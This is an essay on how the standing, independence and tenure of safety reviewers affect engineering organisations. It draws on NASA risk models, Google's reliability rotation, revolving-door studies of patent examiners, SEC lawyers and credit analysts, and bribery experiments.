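An invented example shows how much the initial number of strong engineers can affect a review office's later makeup. The office has 20 engineers, and a fifth leave each year, with strong and weak ones leaving at the same rate. When at least half the staff are strong, strong engineers fill all four vacancies. Otherwise, only weak ones apply. An office that starts with 11 strong engineers will have about 17 after five years, while one that starts with nine will have about three.

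Suppose the second office borrows three strong engineers from building roles for two years. Strong engineers then make up 12 of its 23 people, just over half, so the office starts to attract good recruits. By the time the three return to building roles, about 13 of the 20 permanent staff are strong, and the office keeps improving without them. Rotation works well here because the example assumes that applicants care only about the office's reputation.

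In *Demonstration of a New Dynamic Approach to Risk Analysis* (Dulac, Owens and colleagues, 2007), NASA employees explained why colleagues had thought poorly of safety staff. Some said safety staff habitually pointed out problems without offering solutions. Others said colleagues doubted the safety staff's technical ability and leadership.

Deadlines can also start the downward cycle. *A Hybrid Approach to the Creation of Dynamic Risk Management Models*, a companion paper by Dulac, Owens and colleagues, describes how managers who fall behind schedule give safety work lower priority. Safety staff lose influence, and their analyses get worse and arrive later. Engineers then have to redo more of the design, which puts the project further behind.

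Managers may respond to poor work by writing more detailed procedures. Marais and Leveson, in *Archetypes for Organisational Safety*, warn that skilled workers can see this as a sign of distrust and leave for more interesting jobs. Their example is plant maintenance, but a reviewer whose job shrinks to filling in a checklist might well react the same way.

Managers can intervene at any step in the cycle, though each measure has a weakness.

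| Step in the cycle | What managers can do | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Good engineers avoid the work | Offer a better job afterward | People come for the next job and avoid arguments in this one |
| Reviews get weaker | Provide time, data and test equipment | Builders may still ignore the results |
| Builders stop listening | Let reviewers hold up a design or release | Weak reviewers may hold up the wrong things |
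| Standing falls further | Give public credit for problems caught early | Nobody sees the accident that didn't happen |

### How the MIT models work

After the Columbia accident, researchers at MIT built computer models of how NASA made decisions about safety. They used system dynamics, a method for studying systems whose parts keep affecting one another. These models track "stocks," quantities that build up or run down, such as the number of experienced engineers, and "flows," the rates at which stocks change.

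The 2007 report illustrates this with news spreading among 100 people. The rate at which people learn the news is the number who know it multiplied by the number who don't, divided by 100. At first only one person knows, so the rate is 1 × 99 / 100, or about one person per unit of time. When half of them know, it is 50 × 50 / 100, or 25. It then falls as fewer people are left to tell. The computer keeps recalculating the rate and updating the two stocks.

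When news begins to spread, each person who learns it helps it spread faster, which modelers call a reinforcing loop. A balancing loop works against change, as when managers who see a project falling behind push people to work faster. Marais and Leveson point out that a reinforcing loop often starts slowly, so people may not notice it until it is hard to stop. Cuts to safety staff are especially easy to misjudge because they may seem harmless for years before an accident.

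### The 2005 model: when a new authority loses credibility

NASA responded to the Columbia board's recommendations by planning an independent technical authority. Senior engineers called technical warrant holders would control technical requirements and have budgets separate from the programs. In *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems*, Dulac, Leveson and colleagues (2005) tested the plan with a model that linked nine parts of the shuttle program, including launch rates, safety staffing and the new authority. They ran the model 200 times, each time randomly changing the authority's settings by up to 30 percent in either direction.

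In more than 75 percent of the runs, the authority quickly became credible and kept risk low for a long time, though its effectiveness slipped somewhat as success made people complacent. In the other runs, it gained credibility at first but then lost it, because it lacked some combination of money, staff and support and couldn't keep influencing decisions. Beyond a tipping point, each loss of credibility led to another.

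Accidents then brought more money for safety, but the authority no longer had enough credibility to make much difference. Its overworked staff issued many waivers so that the shuttle could keep flying. In the model, at least, money that arrives late in the cycle does not restore an office's standing.

The 75 percent figure depends on the settings the researchers started from and how far they varied them, so it isn't the real authority's chance of success. Each run also covered 1,000 months, or more than 80 years, far longer than NASA flew the shuttle.

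The model's results on warning signs are more useful. Waivers piled up only once risk was already rising fast, while a backlog of incidents under investigation gave earlier notice. Dulac and colleagues thought one of the most promising signs was whether the authority could keep recruiting the "best of the best." They argued that employees know very well which assignments their organization considers important. An organization could monitor this sign by tracking who applies for safety jobs and who leaves them.

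The researchers also found a weakness in NASA's plan. The warrant holders relied on "trusted agents," engineers who worked for both them and the projects. The agents brought current knowledge, much as builders on reviewing tours do, but they still faced project budgets and deadlines. A heavy workload could also make them less alert to safety problems.

### The 2007 model: more power and better people

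The second model covered the part of NASA that was developing new spacecraft to carry astronauts after the shuttle. The researchers interviewed 44 employees at headquarters and three field centers over three months. The employees described how NASA worked, named the risks that worried them and commented on parts of the model.

The model scored each simulated project's safety on how much designers used hazard analyses (studies of what could cause an accident), how good those analyses were, and how many of the finished designs met all their safety requirements. The score can show that one run was safer than another by these measures, but it doesn't give the probability of an accident, and doubling it would not necessarily halve the number of accidents. The researchers told readers not to focus too closely on the numbers and mostly described their results in words.

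The fourth of the six scenarios varied safety analysts' power and authority, and their status and credibility, by up to 50 percent above and below the starting values. High values made the system much safer but development slightly slower and more expensive. When safety analysts were weak, managers could save time by accepting unresolved design problems or leaving operators to work around them. Stronger analysts removed this option, so engineers had to do more work to fix the designs.

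The scenario supports giving safety staff more influence, but it can't separate the effect of standing from that of formal power because the researchers varied both together. They had reason to test the two separately, since after Challenger NASA's head of safety had high rank but no direct authority.

For the fifth scenario, the researchers assigned highly regarded technical leaders to safety jobs. This had a "very high impact on safety" and almost no effect on cost or schedule. The leaders produced good analyses in time for the design work and had enough credibility to make sure designers used them. Engineers therefore built safety into the design early and avoided expensive changes later.

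On this basis, Dulac and colleagues recommended that NASA give high priority to putting such leaders in safety roles, possibly by rotating in "rising stars." They called this a "relatively effortless way" to improve the standing and influence of safety engineers. It would be harder on the design teams that had to give up their best people, a loss the discussion of the scenario doesn't mention. The scenario also doesn't cover the leaders' return to their old teams, so it can't show whether they would be lenient with colleagues they expected to rejoin.

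### What the simulations can't confirm

Several interviewees said that how colleagues see safety staff affects the staff's influence. Many said that when managers assign their most respected people to a problem, everyone else concludes that the problem matters. The researchers then built a model in which the status and credibility of safety staff largely determine their effect on the design. They also made the use of hazard analyses part of the safety score, so it is unsurprising that respected leaders improved that score.

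The simulations therefore show what would follow if respect works as the interviewees believed, but they can't confirm that it does. The researchers acknowledged that factors such as credibility are hard to measure and that their influence "might not be completely understood." The interviewees may well have been right, since they had seen safety meetings firsthand, but asking more people at NASA the same questions would not have tested their belief.

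The results on project time are somewhat more informative. In the model, stronger safety review mostly delayed projects less than many managers would expect, because good early analysis saved work later. In another scenario, pushing hard to keep to the schedule changed the completion time by less than 2 percent and made the system much less safe. These results also depend on assumptions, in this case about how often rushed engineers make mistakes and how much work it takes to fix them. But a company could check those assumptions against its own project records more easily than it could measure respect.

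### Reliability engineers and testers at software companies

Google's site reliability engineers keep its online services working. This is a building role, so a tour with them is not the same as a tour in independent review. But reliability work has a recognition problem similar to that of safety work, because users notice it mainly when something breaks.

In *Adventures in SRE-land* (Newson, 2016), Google described its Mission Control program, in which product development engineers spend six months as reliability engineers. According to an interview published by Container Solutions, any developer could apply with a manager's permission and could go on call, available to respond when a service fails. Google wanted more of its engineers to understand how hard it is to build and run reliable services at its scale. The program was therefore meant to improve product development as well as help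 the reliability teams.

Google also gave reliability work some visible prestige. In *SRE への冒険の始まり* (2016), the Japanese version of the announcement, Newson describes a jacket that Google gives its reliability engineers. The jacket has a patch modeled on one that flight director Gene Kranz commissioned for NASA's mission controllers in Houston.

Google's rules for the job probably matter more than the jacket. According to O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE*, Google limits operational work to half of a reliability engineer's time, and the engineer should spend the rest on coding projects. When operational work exceeds the limit, the reliability team sends the excess back to the product developers, who may have to go on call. The limit keeps reliability engineers practiced at coding, which developers respect, and sending back the excess gives developers a reason to write software that breaks less often.

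Demand for reliability engineers also helps their standing. Google's *The Evolving SRE Engagement Model* explains that, by design, more development teams ask for their support than they can help. Teams that don't get full support can use written guides or ask for advice. NASA's safety offices were in a much weaker position because they depended on income from the programs they checked.

These rules make it difficult to tell how much the rotation program itself contributed. The early publicity doesn't help, since Newson was only about to start a six-month stint when the announcement came out, according to Data Center Knowledge. Newson was also an unusual participant, still officially a developer advocate (someone who explains a company's technology to outside programmers) when GCP Podcast recorded *Site Reliability Engineering with Paul Newson* during the rotation. Keeping that job made the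 move less risky, and a volunteer's enthusiasm is little evidence of whether developers who took part later won promotion.

Letting engineers move from safety to building roles may also help. The Container Solutions interview mentions new graduates who start in reliability engineering, dislike it and transfer to development. Engineers are more likely to try a job if they know they can leave it for a building role.

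Some software companies have instead abolished testing as a separate career. Microsoft, for example, merged many of its testing and development jobs in the mid-2010s. This makes practical sense because much of a tester's work had become programming as automated tests replaced manual ones, and developers who test their own code can find mistakes sooner than if they hand it to another team.

Merging the jobs means nobody has to choose a less respected career, but it also removes the people whose main job was to find fault with the product. A company that can withdraw a faulty update within minutes may be able to accept that loss, but it would be much riskier for a spacecraft.

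### When rotation makes standing worse

Managers may use a rotation scheme to get rid of their weaker engineers for a while. In the invented example, three weak visitors would lower the office's share of strong engineers from nine in 20 to nine in 23. Their mistakes would also confirm builders' low opinion of the office.

A company could try to attract better people to safety work by making a tour in a safety role a condition of promotion. Ambitious engineers would then apply, but many would want the credential more than the work. They would have good reason not to argue with a senior builder who might later help decide their promotion. If the tours were short, many of the safety staff would also be new to the job at any given time.

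To prevent this, the reviewing office needs to choose its own recruits and be able to turn people down. Careful selection will do little for the posts' standing unless colleagues know the posts are hard to get, as they do with field posts at Naval Reactors and places at test pilot schools.

Recruits also need authority. A talented engineer who spends two years writing safety reports that nobody has to act on will probably tell colleagues so after returning to a building role. That would hurt the safety office's reputation, so a tour without authority could discourage more good people than it attracts.

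That authority has to last after enthusiasm for a reform fades. Leveson, Barrett and colleagues (2005) argue in *Modeling, Analyzing, and Engineering NASA's Safety Culture* that organizations tend to undo structural changes when people's shared values stay the same, as happened with NASA's reforms after Challenger.

The jobs people get after a safety tour may be what most persuades others to apply for one. If people regularly return to better posts, their colleagues will notice without an official campaign. As at Naval Reactors, an engineer's next job should not depend on the people whose work they review.

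Individual success stories can't show what a safety tour usually does for a career. An organization that selects people competitively for these tours could use its own records to compare the later promotions of engineers who won a place with those of engineers who narrowly missed one. The two groups should be similar in ability, so a large difference would probably be due to the tour.

Promotions take years to show up, so managers could meanwhile watch signs that Dulac and colleagues identified in their 2007 model, such as the experience of new safety staff, how often designs change because of safety concerns and how often managers overrule safety decisions. If a company's star engineers take safety posts but managers overrule them as often as before, the posts have gained prestige but not influence.

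## Does moving reviewers around keep them independent?

The prospect of a good next job attracts engineers to safety work, but it may also change how they do that work. Economists have made opposite predictions about reviewers who might later work for a firm they review. These reviewers may go easy on the firm to win its favor, or be especially strict to show their skill. Researchers have tested these predictions mainly on people who review patents, accounts and bonds, because those jobs leave records of individual decisions.

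### Why a future job could make a reviewer stricter

Suppose a reviewer earns a salary w and chooses how much effort, e, to put into finding problems. The effort has a personal cost, c(e). With probability p(e), a firm in the industry later offers a job worth J more than staying. A reviewer who thinks only about career and comfort will choose the effort that maximizes:

w + p(e)J − c(e)

The salary doesn't affect how hard the reviewer works because, as Brezis and Weiss (1997) point out, the reviewer receives it regardless of effort. The choice depends on whether more effort makes the job offer more or less likely.

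If firms mainly want friends at the agency, a thorough reviewer annoys them, so the reviewer's chance of a later job (p) falls as their effort (e) rises. Brezis and Weiss call a well-paid later job an implicit bribe, which firms can use where open bribes are too risky. If firms want technical skill, p rises with e, and the hope of a job makes the reviewer work harder.

Che (1995), in *Revolving Doors and the Optimal Tolerance for Agency Collusion*, described two ways the second case can arise. Reviewers who study the industry to make themselves employable may become better at reviewing it. They may also review more aggressively to prove their ability to firms that have no better way to judge it. The most able reviewers then tend to move to industry, but the agency can still gain from letting them leave, because reviewers who hope to follow them work harder while they are still at the agency.

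Che also argued that an agency can benefit from tolerating some collusion. A reviewer who hopes to be paid for hiding violations has to find them first, and some of the attempted deals fail. Suppose an honest but unmotivated inspector finds 20 violations a year and reports them all. A corrupt one searches harder, finds 50 and makes deals to hide half of them. The agency now learns of 25 violations instead of 20. That might be an acceptable trade for minor breaches of accounting rules, but it would be a bad one for a reactor, where any of the 25 hidden violations might cause an accident.

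### Why collusion usually takes time

Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (working paper 1985, journal article 1986) analyzes a chain of principal, supervisor and agent. In one example, a worker makes parts, an engineer checks a sample, and the principal sees only the engineer's report and the delivery. If the worker and the engineer can't make a secret deal, the principal can pay the engineer a flat wage, which gives the engineer no reason to lie, and safely base the worker's pay on the report.

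This arrangement fails if the engineer can make a secret deal, because a flat wage gives the engineer no reason to refuse one. In this extreme example, the engineer's reports become worthless, and the principal would do better not to hire an engineer. A principal who can later observe something about the parts' true quality can do better by tying the engineer's pay to what they observe.

The secret reward is seldom cash, because cash would be evidence of a deal. Tirole's examples include defense contractors that give jobs to officials they have dealt with. A contractor can always say it hired the official for their talent, and nobody can prove otherwise.

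No court will enforce such a deal, so the reviewer needs another reason to expect the builder to keep its side. Tirole's main answer is that the two will meet again. Let T be the value of what the builder gives up to return a favor, V the value of the future favors it would lose by cheating, and r the chance that the two will deal with each other again. The builder keeps its promise if rV is greater than T. If T is 10 and V is 30, the builder will keep its word only when the chance of another meeting is above one in three.

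Moving the reviewer elsewhere lowers r. Tirole therefore suggested making supervisors switch agents fairly often, and cited France's mobile corps of senior civil servants as an example. But a long relationship gives a supervisor better information. Consulting firms, another of Tirole's examples of short relationships, are expensive and often get limited access to the information they need. A sense of honor or a wish not to hurt someone face to face can also sustain collusion between people who will never meet again.

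### Patent examiners favor the firms that later hire them

The strongest evidence of leniency comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office. Its examiners decide whether to grant a patent, and many leave to join the law firms that file applications for inventors. After two years, an examiner typically earns $75,000 to $104,000, including incentive pay, while a new patent attorney can earn up to $160,000. Supervisors must approve examiners' decisions but are usually too busy to look closely.

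Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, linked just over a million patent applications to the examiners who decided them and to those examiners' later employers. The patent office groups examiners into highly specialized units and distributes applications within each unit roughly at random, so an examiner can't easily help a favorite firm by choosing its best applications. The researchers could also compare how one examiner treated different firms and how different examiners treated the same firm.

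Examiners granted 12.6 to 17.6 percent more patents to firms that later hired them, a difference of 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points. This could be innocent, since an examiner who admires a firm's work might approve more of its applications and later apply for a job there for the same reason.

Several further tests make that less likely. Examiners who later left for a law firm also granted 6.2 to 11 percent more patents to other firms in their new employer's ZIP code, which had not hired them but might have. They were also more generous to firms near the college they had attended, and where they studied was a good predictor of where they later worked. Examiners who stayed at the patent office showed no such preference. The favoritism was strongest in years when firms were hiring many examiners, which an examiner's personal tastes would not explain.

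Patents that examiners granted to their future employers also received 21 to 27 percent fewer citations from later patents, which suggests that leniency let weaker inventions through.

Tabakovic and Wollmann stress that none of this requires an explicit bargain, since an examiner may just avoid antagonizing a firm that could one day be an employer. They don't conclude that the office should stop examiners from joining law firms, since a ban might put talented people off becoming examiners, and the hope of a later job might make examiners work harder overall.

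### Lawyers who left the SEC were no softer in court

deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes?*, found almost the opposite at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces US securities law. They traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. By the end of the study, 196 were still at the SEC, 103 had joined private law firms and 37 had gone elsewhere.

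The researchers judged how aggressive a lawyer had been by the damages the SEC collected, whether the case also led to criminal proceedings, and whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive personally. They couldn't use the number of cases won because 93 percent of cases settled. In cases that involved damages, lawyers who later joined law firms had obtained higher amounts than other lawyers, but the two groups did not differ on the other two measures.

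The pattern was clearer among lawyers whose new firms specialized in defending clients against the SEC. For each additional case in the sample that a firm had defended, the lawyers it hired had obtained 28 percent more in damages while at the SEC. They were also 6.8 percent more likely to have had a case lead to criminal proceedings and 7.4 percent more likely to have charged the chief executive. These firms had the most to gain from a sympathetic lawyer at the SEC, yet they hired lawyers who had been tough on the companies they prosecuted.

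The firms may have been hiring the most able lawyers rather than rewarding effort. The researchers allowed for experience and attendance at an Ivy League law school, which are rough measures of ability. They also pointed out that if ability explained everything, lawyers who left for less specialized firms should have been tougher too, but they weren't.

On some measures, lawyers who left the SEC for specialist firms had shown signs of leniency if they worked in Washington, close to senior SEC officials, or if their new firm already employed many former SEC staff. Connections would be most useful in these cases.

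A smaller part of the study is relevant to builders who become reviewers. It found no systematic difference in the results of SEC lawyers who had previously worked for private firms. The evidence is weak, based on 195 pairings of a lawyer with a case, but there is no sign in it that people from industry are generally lenient toward industry.

### Credit analysts can be accurate and biased

Credit-rating analysts judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, and some later go to work for companies they have rated. *Revolving doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) compares these analysts' ratings with other agencies' ratings of the same companies. Suppose one agency normally rates a company a notch higher than other agencies do. If the gap grows to two notches before the analyst leaves to join that company, the extra notch is the estimate of favoritism. This method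 accounts for real changes in the company's finances, since those should affect every agency's rating.

Cornaggia and colleagues found that analysts inflated their future employers' ratings before changing jobs, but found no evidence that they inflated other companies' ratings. According to Tabakovic and Wollmann, the effect was modest, roughly 10 percent of a standard deviation in ratings. deHaan and colleagues cite a 2013 paper by Cornaggia and colleagues in which these analysts were generally tough raters until their last year.

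Analysts who rate complex securities may move to the investment banks that sell them. In *The Job Rating Game* (2019), Kempf estimated that a one-standard-deviation rise in an analyst's chance of being hired by such a bank made their ratings 38 to 44 percent more accurate. But analysts were more likely to be hired by a bank if they had been optimistic about its securities, which encouraged bias toward a bank where they hoped to work.

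### Why the studies disagree

Kempf's result suggests that both predictions can be true of the same person. An analyst can build a reputation through many careful ratings and still be generous in one. The studies of patents and company ratings looked for and found special treatment of future employers. The SEC study mostly compared lawyers with one another, which is better for detecting a general change in effort than for detecting a favor to one firm.

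Decisions also differ in how many people see them. The SEC's court cases are public, so law firms can see who won large damages. A patent examiner makes many decisions that few people outside the case read, so being strict or lenient has little effect on the examiner's reputation.

The SEC study also covers only cases in which the agency had already decided to sue. An SEC lawyer who wanted to favor a firm might do so earlier, by letting an investigation lapse. Michael Smallberg of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, made this objection in The New York Times' *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts S.E.C*. The researchers acknowledged the gap, which exists because the SEC does not publish the names of companies it investigates but never charges. They indirectly tested for leniency in cases with heavy media coverage, which the SEC would find hard to drop, and found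 no sign of it there.

*The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* examines financial firms that hired former regulators as executives between 2001 and 2015. Their shares rose by an average of 0.6 percent, relative to their industry, on the day of the announcement. Investors evidently thought the new executives were valuable, but the rise in share prices doesn't show whether they valued the executives' expertise, their influence or both.

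Engineers who review dangerous technology probably resemble patent examiners more than SEC trial lawyers. They make many small technical judgments in private, such as whether a test result is close enough to the limit or an explanation is good enough to close a question. If a reviewer is lenient on one of these, anyone else is unlikely to notice unless something fails. The comparison isn't exact, because an engineer whose approval leads to a fatal accident has far more to lose than an examiner who grants a weak patent.

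### Bribery experiments with changing partners

None of these studies tests whether moving reviewers around prevents favoritism. That is hard to measure in real offices because people hide corruption, and officials often introduce rotation just after a scandal, when people are already more careful. When the German government ordered rotation in sensitive parts of its administration in 1998, *Staff Rotation* (Abbink, 1999) tested the idea in a laboratory in Bonn.

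Participants, mostly students, played 30 rounds as either a firm or an official. The instructions did not mention bribery. In each round, the firm could send the official up to nine units of money, and the experimenter tripled whatever the official accepted. The official then chose between an honest decision, worth 36 units to each of them, and a manipulated one, worth 56 to the firm and 30 to the official. A manipulated decision also took three units from each of the 16 other people in the session. Each accepted bribe carried a 0.3 percent chance that both players would lose everything they had earned.

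An official who takes a bribe might return the favor only if they expect to meet the firm again. When the firm pays a bribe of six units and a small fee for making the offer, each side ends up with 48 units if the official manipulates the decision. But the official gets 54 by taking the bribe and deciding honestly. Apart from a sense of fairness, the official's only reason to keep the bargain is the hope of more bribes in later rounds, as in Tirole's analysis.

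| Result | Same partner every round | New random partner each round |
|---|---|---|
| Average bribe offered | 2.93 units | 1.65 units |
| Share of decisions manipulated | 43.3% | 14.3% |

Changing partners reduced bribes by 44 percent and manipulated decisions by 67 percent. Firms' smaller offers explain only part of the drop in manipulated decisions, because officials who received a bribe were also less likely to return the favor. About a third of rounds still included an offer, and firms tended to offer more after meeting a compliant official, even though they would probably face a different one next time.

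A later experiment, *Committed to reciprocate on a bribe or blow the whistle* (2020), studied officials who had committed to returning any favor they accepted. Rotation did not reduce the share of firms that offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer of them and so made fewer bad decisions. The two experiments differ on how firms respond to rotation, but both found that it reduces bad decisions.

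Abbink's groups were small, and the experiment left out the drawbacks of rotation, such as the need for training and the loss of local knowledge. It compared a permanent partner with a new one every few minutes, whereas real rotation schemes leave people together for years. The participants were anonymous and could not become friends, so the results provide evidence about favors for money but very little about shared outlooks.

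The patent office assigns applications largely at random, much as Abbink did, yet examiners there still favored their future employers. One reason may be that large law firms file thousands of applications and so deal with the same examiners repeatedly. Another is that a single job offer can reward years of leniency. Random assignment can't remove that incentive when every firm an examiner deals with is a possible employer.

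### Auditors, bank examiners and resident inspectors

Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, US law has required the partner who leads a listed company's audit to hand the work over after five years. The new partner has no friendships with the company's finance staff to protect and may question something the last one had stopped noticing. The outgoing partner also has a reason to be careful in the final year, knowing that a colleague will soon go through the same accounts.

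When an audit partner rotates off, the company can keep the same accounting firm and still pays its fees. A new partner who loses the client will disappoint the same employer as the old one would have. Auditors can also still hope for a job with a client. deHaan and colleagues report that, among studies of companies that hired their former auditors, several found that the quality of the accounts stayed the same or improved, and others found that it got worse.

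Evidence on bank examiners is less worrying than the patent results. Tabakovic and Wollmann note that studies comparing examiners across states or over time have tended not to find capture. But such comparisons may miss an outlook that nearly all examiners share. Kwak recounts an anecdote about a regulator who told a bank executive, "I'm one of you." That regulator might have behaved just like colleagues elsewhere. Moving that person to another large bank would have ended some friendships, but the executives there would probably have held similar views.

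The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's limit on resident inspectors is a still weaker form of rotation, because for most of a posting the inspector and the plant's staff can expect to deal with each other for years. In 2025 the commission raised the limit from seven years to ten, hoping to reduce vacancies. If every inspector stayed to the limit, this would cut forced moves by 30 percent. The actual drop is probably smaller, because many inspectors leave before they reach the limit.

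Some companies own several nuclear plants, so an inspector who transfers from one plant to another may still be inspecting the same potential employer. In that case, the transfer breaks ties with the local staff but has little effect on any hope of a job with the company.

### Matching the remedy to the kind of capture

| Measure | Hope of a job or money | Shared outlook | Dependence on the builder's data |
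|---|---|---|---|
| Moving reviewers between projects | Makes repeated favors harder, but leaves job prospects in the industry | Weakens ties to one team | Can make it worse, because newcomers know less |
| A waiting period before joining a reviewed firm | Makes the job worth less | Little effect | No effect |
| The reviewer's own tests and measurements | Makes leniency easier to detect | Little effect | Reduces it directly |

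Waiting periods reduce J, the value of the future job, but often not by much. Suppose a firm would pay a reviewer $50,000 a year more for ten years. If the reviewer must first spend one of those years in another job at the old salary, the gain falls from $500,000 to $450,000. A reviewer who can't find other work in the meantime loses far more, so the rule deters favoritism more strongly, but it also makes people less willing to become reviewers.

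Rules on leaving a regulator for industry differ in what they prevent. US law makes a bank's senior examiner wait a year before working for that bank. The SEC's looser rules bar former staff from representing anyone before the agency on matters they personally handled, and for two years require them to notify it when they represent clients on other matters. Senior officials also can't appear before the SEC for clients during their first year away. But POGO's *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm* points out that Robert Khuzami, a former head of enforcement, could still advise his new firm behind the scenes during that year. The rule stops a former official from calling old colleagues about a client, but it does little to reduce the value of the job, which might have influenced the official while still at the SEC.

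Stricter rules could also remove the benefits that Che predicted. Kempf warns that preventing analysts from joining banks, without otherwise changing their pay, may make ratings worse. deHaan and colleagues expect that closing the revolving door at the SEC would force it to pay more or accept weaker lawyers. An agency that bars its reviewers from taking industry jobs therefore needs to give them another reason to do excellent work, such as promotion within the agency.

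Rotation and waiting periods don't help a reviewer who has to take the builder's figures on trust. Rotation may make the reviewer more dependent, because someone new to a post needs the builder's staff to explain how things work. It also achieves little if the organization under review can influence who the replacements are, as the shuttle program did when it gradually took over NASA's safety panel.

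### When the tour ends back with the builder

Most of these studies concern reviewers who might later work for a firm they review. An engineer temporarily moved from a building role to a safety role often knows they will return to work for the people they review. In Tirole's terms, r is close to one, because the reviewer and the builder are certain to deal with each other again. Rotation normally makes a promised favor less believable, but a guaranteed return makes it more believable.

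Suppose a reviewer finds a flaw that would delay a project by three months. Reporting it would earn them a better reputation, worth 4 units to their career, but lose them the project manager's goodwill, worth 10 units if they ever work for that manager. A career reviewer with a one-in-five chance of taking a job there has an expected loss of 2 units, so reporting the flaw leaves them 2 units ahead on average. An engineer who is certain to return loses the full 10 and ends up 6 units behind. Many engineers would report the flaw anyway, out of conscience or fear of an accident, but the returning engineer would have to act against their career interests to do so.

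The guarantee also weakens the incentive to be strict. Lawyers at the SEC had to impress a law firm to be hired by it, whereas engineers with a right of return have a job waiting however well or badly they review. But they don't know how their old manager will treat them, and that manager may value a smooth approval more than a clever objection. If leniency grows as the next job gets closer, as it seems to have done among the credit analysts, a short tour is especially risky, because the last year makes up half of a two-year tour.

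A waiting period can't solve this problem, because it would bar the engineer from the job that a right of return guarantees. The organization can instead change which work the engineer reviews or where they go afterward. Nuclear plants' peer evaluators return to a different company from the one they inspected, whereas members of Boeing's unit stay at the company whose work they review. Within a single organization, an engineer could review a project run by a manager who will have no say over their next post, and then return to a different division. A company with one dominant project can't easily arrange this, because the same few managers control almost every good building job.

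## How long should a reviewer stay before moving on?

A reviewer who needs a year to learn the job and stays for two is fully competent only in the second year, when they are also closest to moving on. A longer stay makes more use of what they have learned, but it also gives them more time to form attachments and lets their knowledge of building go out of date.

### Learning the job

Suppose a reviewer takes L years to become fully competent and stays for T years in all. The reviewer is then fully competent for a fraction 1 − L/T of the tour. If L is one year, that is 50 percent of a two-year tour, 67 percent of a three-year tour and 80 percent of a five-year tour. These figures, like the other worked examples below, are illustrations and not measurements.

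Tour length also determines how many people an office has to recruit. An office of 60 reviewers needs 20 newcomers a year if tours last three years, but only 10 if they last six. If each newcomer needs a year to become competent and takes up a quarter of an experienced reviewer's time during that year, three-year tours leave the office with the equivalent of 35 experienced reviewers (40, minus five for teaching). Six-year tours leave it with 47.5 (50, minus 2.5), over a third more from the same number of staff.

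The formula undervalues learners by counting their work as worthless. The US patent office's production targets give a rough idea of how much learners can do. Nazzaro (2008), in *U.S. Patent and Trademark Office*, reported that a junior examiner of data-processing applications had 45.1 hours to do work that a more senior examiner had to finish in 31.6. The office thus expected the junior examiner to work at about 70 percent of the senior one's speed. These targets don't measure accuracy, though, and a newcomer who works quickly may still miss an important flaw.

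### How long competence takes

One year may be an optimistic value for L. Patent examiners need four to six years on the job to become fully proficient, according to Nazzaro. If L is five years, even an examiner who stays for ten is fully proficient for only half that time.

Many leave much sooner. From 2002 through 2006 the patent office hired 3,672 examiners, but its examining staff grew by only 1,644 because 1,643 left the agency and 385 moved to other jobs within it. About 70 percent of those departures came within five years of joining, and nearly a third within the first year. In a survey, 67 percent of examiners named the production targets among the main reasons they would consider leaving. The office lost its investment in training the people who left, just as it would have if it had rotated them out.

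GAO's *Coast Guard* (2022) reports that 80 percent of the US Coast Guard's ship safety inspectors were military personnel, who move to a new location every three or four years. An inspector needs at least three years as an apprentice to qualify as a "journeyman," and at least three more to become an "advanced journeyman." Someone on a three-year tour may therefore qualify only as the tour ends. A shipping industry representative told GAO that inspectors need several years to learn which local vessels tend to have problems, and then move away.

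GAO criticized this practice as early as 1979. By 2020 the Coast Guard was short more than 400 inspectors, and officials blamed much of the shortage on having to keep training junior officers who then left inspection for leadership jobs. But they also said the shortage generally came from unfunded positions, so longer tours alone would not have ended it.

A Coast Guard working group concluded that the ideal inspector would spend at least two years as a trainee and then two tours (about six to eight years) as an inspector. By the formula, that inspector would be fully competent 75 to 80 percent of the time.

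Longer tours can backfire, though. In 2014 the Coast Guard extended tours from four years to five for some enlisted staff who support inspections. It went back to four in 2020 after finding that the longer tours held back professional development and that five years in an unpopular place made people less likely to stay in the service.

### What turnover costs weapons programs

Managers of US weapons programs have building roles, but their turnover has attracted far more study than that of reviewers. Acquisition Talk's *The problem of program manager tenure in DoD* (2023) traces official concern about this turnover to 1956. GAO's *Best Practices* (2005) compared the Pentagon with companies such as Toyota and Siemens. The companies kept managers on a project until it ended, mainly to hold them accountable for the result, while the Pentagon's managers generally left within three to four years.

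In 2013 RAND calculated that 370 completed terms as program manager lasted 33.7 months on average. An earlier GAO estimate was 17.2 months, but RAND had a larger sample and left out managers still in the job, whose unfinished terms would have lowered the average. According to GAO, major programs now expect to take more than 12 years to deliver a first usable capability, by which time a program would be on its fifth manager at RAND's average.

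A reviewer who moved on that quickly would rarely find out whether a design they had approved worked, so they would miss the chance to learn from their mistakes. This matters less where products take months to develop instead of years. An organization could also send former reviewers the test results for systems they had approved.

The evidence that turnover itself damages programs is thin. RAND cites a single study, an Air Force officer's thesis on space systems, which linked longer tenure to lower cost growth. Managers of failing programs may also leave or lose their jobs early, in which case the program's problems would explain the short tenure.

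Making people stay has also proved hard. In 2007 the Pentagon told program managers to serve four years, but RAND found no clear sign that anyone enforced such policies, and officers still had to change jobs to win promotion. In 2025 the Pentagon, which now uses the name Department of War, admitted in its *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* that in many cases it "has not adhered to its own policies for length of tenure." According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025), an accompanying memo sets minimum terms of four years and ties managers' incentive pay partly to delivery times.

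If the new rule holds, it could put reviewers at a disadvantage. Military testers, who usually change posts every two to four years, would more often face a manager who has been with the program longer than they have and has a financial reason to finish it quickly.

### How quickly building knowledge fades

An engineer who comes to reviewing from a building role arrives with up-to-date knowledge of how people make the system. Suppose the useful part of that knowledge halves every h years. Its average level over a tour of T years, as a share of the starting level, is:

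h/(T ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−T/h))

Here ln 2 is about 0.693. For a three-year tour with h = 2, the first factor is 2/(3 × 0.693), or 0.96, and the second is 1 − 0.35, or 0.65. Multiplying them gives about 62 percent.

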